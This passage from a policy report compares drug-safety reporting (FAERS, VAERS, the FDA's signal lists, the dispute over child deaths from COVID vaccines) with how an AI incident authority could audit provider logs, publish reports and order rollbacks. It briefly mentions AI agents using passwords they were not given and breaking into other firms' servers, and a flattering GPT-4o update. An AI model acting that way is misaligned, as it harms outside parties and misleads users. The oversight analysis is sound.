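Some checks could reduce this problem. An independent inspector could add artificial conversations with known errors to the logs and check whether the query counts them all. The inspector could also read a random sample of real conversations on the provider's premises, under the same confidentiality rules as the provider's staff. The law would have to require providers to keep logs for a minimum period. Businesses that build products on a model may hold their own copies of the same conversations, which an inspector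 could compare with the provider's.

### Privacy, secrecy and outcomes elsewhere

Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than medical records, and removing a name does little to protect a user who has described their job, town and family. Keeping the logs with the provider avoids creating a second copy that someone could steal or demand in court. In a copyright case, for example, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over the company's objections.

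Totals can still reveal individuals. If one query finds 41 users in a small town who discussed suicide, and a second finds 40 after excluding employees of one firm, the two results show that one employee of that firm discussed suicide. Administrators would have to suppress small numbers and limit overlapping queries. This would protect users but hide the rarest events, as in Clio, so an on-site inspector would have to review those separately. Some business customers also pay for services that keep no logs, so queries would find nothing there.

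Conversation totals by model version would show competitors how fast a product was growing and what people used it for. This is a reason to keep the totals confidential, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator, since drug companies already give the FDA confidential sales figures. The regulator could publish rates with their margins of error, without the number of conversations.

Medical records contain both the vaccination and the illness, while an AI provider's logs usually contain only the conversation. The logs may show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether the user took it. OpenAI has linked its logs to outside information on a small scale. The 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* combined the usage of about 130,000 people with data on their jobs and education, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100.

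Researchers could link logs to hospital records in the same way if users consented, but they would need a very large number of volunteers. At the worldwide suicide rate, about 90 in a million volunteers would die by suicide each year. A 10% higher risk would add nine deaths, which is well within the year-to-year variation due to chance. Volunteers might also differ from the users at greatest risk. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common than suicides, so studying them would give an answer sooner.

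Linking records is easier for AI agents than for drugs, because a provider's logs can contain the harmful act. A regulator could ask how many runs had internet access and in how many of those an agent used a password it had not been given for the task. The number of runs with internet access would supply the denominator that precursor rates lack. If an agent attacked another firm, investigators could match the times and network addresses in the provider's logs with those in the victim's, without learning anyone's medical history. Neither method would cover models that people download and run on their own computers, since the developer has no logs of what those copies do.

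## Publishing reports and acting on signals

Once drug regulators have reports and signals, they must decide what to tell the public and what to require of the manufacturer. American agencies publish most reports before anyone has checked them, which helps outsiders find problems but also helps them make false claims. An AI authority would face the same decisions, and its published reports could also teach someone how to repeat an attack.

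### What the public can see

Anyone can search American reports of drug and vaccine reactions, with patients' identities removed. The agencies warn that a report does not show that the product caused the harm. Until 2026 the FDA released its drug data every quarter, but its new platform, AEMS, publishes reports in close to real time. The agency calls AEMS a step towards "radical transparency" and expects it to reduce freedom-of-information requests for unreleased reports.

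In 2007, Congress required the FDA to publish its quarterly list of potential signals and to screen reports every two weeks. A 2016 law dropped the two-week requirement and required the FDA to publish its criteria for posting a signal. According to the FDA, each signal appears only in the quarter when staff first identify it. Staff later add the outcome, so readers can check whether the agency finished its review. Staff archive a quarter's list once every signal on it has an outcome.

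Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, objected to the change in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026). He said that releasing unvetted data is dangerous because people draw their own conclusions, which may be wrong, and bypass the FDA's experts. But the quarterly files also contained unvetted reports, so his objection applies to the old system too. The main effect of real-time release is to remove a delay of up to a few months, during which FDA staff could look at a sudden cluster of reports before the public did.

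### What outsiders have found

In 2008 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, searched the FDA's data for reports on varenicline (Chantix), a drug that helps people stop smoking. The FDA had already warned of psychiatric symptoms. The institute also reported accidents, blackouts and seizures, and within days the Federal Aviation Administration barred pilots and air traffic controllers from taking the drug.

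In 2009 the FDA added its strongest type of warning, about psychiatric effects, to the label of the smoking-cessation drug varenicline. It removed that warning in 2016, after a trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events. Outsiders can speed up a warning, but their signals need the same testing as the agency's own.

Public data also let outsiders check whether companies obey the rules. Without the companies' cooperation, researchers found that companies were late with one in ten urgent reports and did worst with reports of deaths.

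### Death counts

In December 2025, Senator Ron Johnson (2025), a Wisconsin Republican, wrote to the health secretary that VAERS had recorded 38,913 deaths worldwide associated with COVID-19 vaccines, 9,299 of them (23.9%) within two days of vaccination. He added that the total was more alarming because VAERS misses most adverse events.

When hundreds of millions of people receive an injection, some will die within two days by coincidence. A little under 1% of Americans die each year, so if 100 million of them received a harmless injection on a random day, about 4,800 would die within two days. The real rate is lower because clinics rarely vaccinate people who are close to death, but Americans received more than 600 million doses. Families and doctors are also more likely to report a death that follows a dose by a day than one that follows it by three months. The cluster of reported deaths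 in the first two days is therefore weak evidence of harm without a comparison group.

Some writers go further and multiply the count. In *As Social Media Posts Spike Quoting The 2025 Leaked Prasad FDA Memo*, a newsletter post, Farber gives 39,077 deaths, asks whether that many Americans were killed, and says this is about 1% of the true toll. That would make the true toll 3.9 million, more than the number of Americans who die of all causes in a year. The 39,077 is also close to Johnson's worldwide total, so it probably includes people in other countries. VAERS misses most mild events, but the reporting rate for mild events can't be applied to deaths. Multiplying by 100 would also count each coincidental death in the database as 100 vaccine deaths.

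### The dispute over children's deaths

A separate dispute was about how to interpret individual cases. On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told his staff in a memo that at least ten American children had died because of COVID-19 vaccines. In the memo, which the FDA has posted, he wrote that staff had analysed 96 deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024. He called the coding conservative and said the real number was higher. He treated deaths that reviewers had rated certain, probable or possible as "broadly considered as related to the product".

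The memo gave no details of the ten cases. Twelve former FDA commissioners and some current staff criticised it, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) objected that Prasad had claimed the vaccines caused the deaths, based on findings that nobody outside the agency could examine. Columbia Law School's *FDA Makes Unjustified Claims about COVID Vaccine Deaths* adds that FDA staff had reviewed the same deaths before and concluded that the vaccine did not cause them.

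The staff's 73-page review, dated 5 December, became public only in May 2026, when Johnson (2026) attached it to another letter. It rated the link to vaccination as certain in none of the 96 deaths, probable in two and possible in five. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* quotes the review's caution that other causes could explain the possible cases. Most of the seven probable or possible cases involved myocarditis, which the vaccines' labels already listed without mentioning deaths from it.

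The memo's figure of ten had a basis in a table that Hart describes in *Two Girls Dropped From FDA's Death Count*, a newsletter critical of the FDA. The head of the vaccine-safety division sent Prasad the table on 22 November, and it listed ten deaths that her team had rated probable or possible. By 5 December the list had seven. The team reclassified as "unassessable" the death of a 12-year-old girl four days after her second dose. Her autopsy showed myocarditis, but tests also found traces of parvovirus, a common childhood infection that can inflame the heart. Prasad protested that the virus turns up incidentally in many children's autopsies. An 8-year-old girl's death also became unassessable, because she died more than 28 days after her dose, she might have had another infection, and the FDA could not obtain an autopsy report.

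People could reasonably disagree about these cases, which show how much a total can depend on a few judgments. Neither list supports the word "because", since a death rated "possible" may have had another cause. But the review does not rule out deaths from the vaccines, and the staff recommended adding fatal myocarditis to the label. Jake Scott, a doctor who criticized the memo in CIDRAP, also says fatal cases are rare but real. He cites a French study in which none of 558 patients with myocarditis after vaccination died in hospital.

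Johnson also claims that FDA officials ignored signals. According to his 2026 letter, senior officials saw an analysis in March 2021 that used a newer algorithm and found 49 cases of extreme masking and about 25 signals of serious events. This argument is better than the one based on the death count, since Harpaz and colleagues later confirmed that masking had affected COVID-19 vaccines in VAERS. But an unmasked signal is not necessarily a real effect, as the high scores for pulmonary embolism in their analysis showed.

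For more than five months, the public had Prasad's number but not the cases behind it. Once the case summaries were released, critics on both sides could question particular decisions, which they could not do with raw VAERS reports or a total.

### Weak studies of public data

Researchers can misuse open data too. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that used any of 36 health datasets. Papers using FAERS increased 5.6-fold between 2022 and 2025, while papers on genomics, their comparison field, increased 1.4-fold. The titles also became more alike, with the share containing "FAERS" rising from 26% to 55% and the share containing "safety" from 7% to 20%.

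Spick and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, are using AI to write many of these studies. They did not read the papers individually and acknowledge that they cannot distinguish paper mills from individual researchers using language models. Some of the growth may also have good causes. Still, disproportionality analysis suits mass production, because a researcher can download the reports, choose a drug and run the same program again. If researchers test 1,000 drug-event pairs with no real link, about 25 will have a lower 95% bound above 1 by chance, and journals may receive papers only on those 25.

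Many papers also claim more than the method allows. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this "spin" and lists three forms: inferring that the drug caused the event, calculating how often the event occurs, and ranking drugs by risk. In a similar dispute in veterinary medicine, a published analysis of reports on Librela, an arthritis drug for dogs, concluded there was a strong suspicion that the drug caused joint and muscle problems. The commentary *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)* replies that a case series without a comparison group could not support that conclusion, though it favours more transparency.

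A group of drug-safety specialists responded with READUS-PV, a checklist of what a published disproportionality analysis should report. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, explain that the surge in these analyses was causing unjustified alarm and burying real signals. Researchers have begun to use the checklist. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* (2026) was submitted with completed copies, and it describes how the researchers removed 3.4 million duplicates from 21.6 million FAERS records, which helps readers repeat the work.

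READUS-PV may do less to reduce the number of weak papers. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls its value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody has tested it. A paper mill can fill in a checklist as easily as a template. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* suggests checking results in a second country's database. All nine reporting-database studies it introduces used FAERS, and only one also used another source. Spick and colleagues want data owners to approve access and require researchers to register their analyses in advance. Registration would expose the 975 unpublished results, but controlled access could have kept out the group that searched the varenicline reports.

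### How a blog post became a study

AI incident data has already produced a similar misunderstanding. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), posted on the AI Incident Database's blog on 2 February 2026, described 108 incidents that the database had added since November. Under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", it described repeated scams in which fake videos of politicians or celebrities promote investments. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Three days after that, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also used the word "study".

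The post is one editor's summary of news reports. It describes real scams, but it has no method for measuring how common they are. The database only records incidents that involve AI, so it cannot be used to work out what share of fraud uses deepfakes or whether that share is growing. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the organisation that runs the database, take the episode as a sign that the public wants such statements and that they require care.

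The number of records also depends on where editors look. In his next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), published in May, Atherton explains that he had been searching news sources in south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Scams and consumer fraud accounted for 22 of the 109 new incidents, and several of the Croatian and Bulgarian ones dated from 2023 or 2024. Monthly counts of new records would therefore have shown a rise in Balkan deepfakes in 2026 that was partly due to more searching. Atherton reminds readers that the records are only a snapshot of what the press has reported.

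The OECD's monitor carries warnings like those on VAERS. Its entry *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a note that the information should not be reported as the organisation's official view. Part of the entry covers experts' forecast that scams will surge, rather than an event. These warnings do little good once someone quotes the headline or the total elsewhere. An AI authority could reduce the problem by putting the limitation in the sentence people will quote, for example "newspapers reported 22 scams", and by publishing a rate whenever it has a denominator.

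### What happens to the FDA's signals

After evaluating a signal, the FDA may decide that no action is necessary. Otherwise it can require a label change or more data, or impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which sets conditions such as special training for doctors or regular blood tests for patients. The FDA also lists suspending marketing and withdrawing the drug as possible outcomes. It can warn doctors and the public at any stage.

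*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in *The BMJ*, followed the 603 potential signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019, a median of 48 a year. The table shows what had happened to them by December 2021.

| Outcome | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 413 of 603 | 68.5% |
| Resolved, among signals at least three years old | 372 of 399 | 93.2% |
| Led to regulatory action | 322 of 413 resolved | 78.0% |
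| Led to a label change | 319 of 413 resolved | 77.2% |
| Led to a safety communication to the public | 59 of 413 resolved | 14.3% |

Nearly all the actions included a label change, so the 78% does not mean that most signals led to a serious restriction. The figure is also high because staff had already picked these signals out of millions of reports.

The researchers then looked for independent evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or case series, which cannot confirm much. Of the 76 resolved signals, 57 had relevant research, and for 17 of those (30%) at least one study supported the FDA's decision. Sentinel had published relevant assessments of only four signals, and none of these assessments supported the FDA's decision.

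This could mean that the FDA relies on evidence it does not publish, or that it changes labels on limited evidence. The latter would not always be a mistake, because a warning is far less disruptive than a withdrawal and a very rare reaction may never be properly studied. But outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies to a given drug. An editorial quoted in Medical Xpress' *Study finds less than a third of FDA regulatory actions are backed* (2022) called for "radical transparency" about the evidence and the basis for regulators' judgments. AEMS uses the same phrase for publishing raw reports, which would not tell readers why the FDA changed a label.

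### What an AI authority could order

An AI authority could use a similar range of measures. It could also have a provider restore an earlier version of a model for every user within hours, an option that does not exist for drugs.

| Measure | Nearest drug action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users and to businesses that build on the model | Label change or safety communication | A known error on a narrow topic | Many people will not read it |
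| Restricted feature, such as no internet access for agents or no long role-play for teenagers | REMS | A harm that depends on one tool or one group of users | Useful work stops too |
| Rollback to an earlier version | None | A fault that started with an update | The old version may have faults of its own |
| Suspended deployment | Suspension or withdrawal | Damage that could spread quickly or that nobody could reverse | People who rely on the product lose it at once |

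The FDA usually responded to signals with label changes, but notices would probably work less well for AI. A doctor or pharmacist stands between a drug's label and the patient, while a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine gets the answer directly. A provider should therefore fix the fault where it can and use notices to reach people the chatbot has already misinformed.

An authority should require less evidence for measures it can easily undo. Cutting off one type of agent from the internet for a day does little harm if the alarm proves false, so one well-documented report of an agent entering an outside system could justify it. A permanent ban would need much more evidence. Temporary measures still do harm. For example, public willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine collapsed after its use was paused for ten days. An authority should therefore set an end date for each temporary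 measure and state in advance what evidence would lift it.

Companies make most of these decisions now. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update on its own initiative. AISI, which found the attacks in its own tests, can advise developers but not give them orders. No US federal agency has general power to roll back a chatbot. The FDA can act against AI medical devices, and road-safety regulators can act against cars. California's motor vehicle department, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits in October 2023. The California and New York laws on frontier models rely on fines.

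The European Union has more authority. National regulators can order companies to correct or withdraw an AI system that presents a risk. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. The clearest precedent so far comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Authorities cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but they could tell hosting sites to remove the files and warn businesses that use them.

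### What triage costs

Storing reports is cheap. The FDA's old databases cost about $6 a report to run, and the agency expects AEMS to save $120 million over five years, which would lower the cost to about $2. Pitts thinks software must do the first search for signals because the agency could never hire enough people to read every report.

Careful review takes much more work. According to Hart, Prasad asked staff in December 2025 to examine about 600 VAERS deaths among people aged 18 to 40 within six weeks, with up to 40 people working on them. In Bloomberg's *FDA Examines Possible Adult Deaths From Covid Shots in Probe* (2025), a spokesperson confirmed that the FDA was examining deaths in several age groups. Even if all 40 people had worked on nothing else, they would have had about two staff-days per death. Eleven months later, Hart writes, Johnson could cite one finished review, of 88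 deaths. Extra staff do not always shorten the time spent on autopsies, hospital records and disagreements between reviewers.

By a rough estimate, an authority handling AI incident reports would spend more on investigating serious incidents than on screening reports. Suppose it receives a million reports a year and software passes 1% to a reviewer, who spends half an hour on each. That is 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. If 200 of those reports describe serious harm to a person and take ten staff-days each, they would need about nine more staff. Ten break-ins by AI agents a year, each occupying five investigators for six weeks, would need another seven.

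The total is about 19 investigators, before counting engineers, lawyers and managers. All the inputs are guesses, and the agent cases are the least certain, since METR and Redwood needed 91 pages to cover one week of one incident. But in this example, about 210 events take five times as much labour as the other 9,800 reports that people read. An authority with a small budget should therefore automate the sorting of routine reports so that its investigators have time for those events. It would also need funding that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. Drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the FDA's work, and AI developers could pay similar fees under a formula set by law.

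### Three ways to publish

An AI authority could publish raw reports as they arrive, publish summaries after review, or keep reports confidential and publish only its findings. The table compares these options for a routine harm, such as wrong advice about medicines, and a security-sensitive one, such as an agent breaking into another company's server.

| Design | Existing example | Routine harms | Security-sensitive events |
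|---|---|---|---|
| Open raw reports | VAERS and AEMS | Outsiders can find patterns that the agency missed, but conversations may identify users and invented reports reach the public at once | Attackers could copy the method before anyone has fixed the weakness |
| Summaries after review | The FDA's list of potential signals | Readers get fewer false alarms, but depend on the agency to choose well and work quickly | Suitable once the summary can leave out the method |
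| Confidential reports, published findings | In part, NASA's aviation reporting system, which keeps names confidential but publishes the reports without them | Users cannot compare products | Companies and staff are more likely to report near misses, but outsiders cannot check the agency |

For routine harms, the authority should normally publish reviewed summaries, with rates for each product and model version. It could also keep a public list, like the FDA's, of every potential signal it is investigating, and record the outcome of each. Unlike the FDA, it should publish the evidence with each outcome, including how many cases it rejected and why. Researchers who first register their question could apply for the full reports, with personal details removed. Someone outside the authority should decide on these applications, because an agency has a motive to refuse its critics.

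Full public access to reports would do more harm with AI than with drugs. A hostile group could submit 200 invented accounts of self-harm and cite the resulting government total the same day. An AI report may also contain weeks of someone's private conversation, whereas drug reports are mostly short entries in a form.

Security-sensitive reports should start out confidential, but the people at risk need a warning immediately. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not have waited for a quarterly summary, and other companies that hosted data for the same agents might have needed to check their servers the same day. The authority could send those companies the network addresses and the type of weakness without naming the victim. It would publish its findings after a fixed period, which could be the 90 days that software-security researchers often give a company to fix a flaw before they publish it.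 The authority could extend that period only if it publicly explained why.

Without a deadline, confidentiality would protect companies long after the danger had passed. The authority should therefore publish a quarterly count of the security-sensitive reports it is withholding and the age of the oldest one. It should name the developer in the final findings unless the report came from an employee through a confidential channel and the name would identify that person. In that case, an investigator could look for the same fault in the developer's logs and publish the results.
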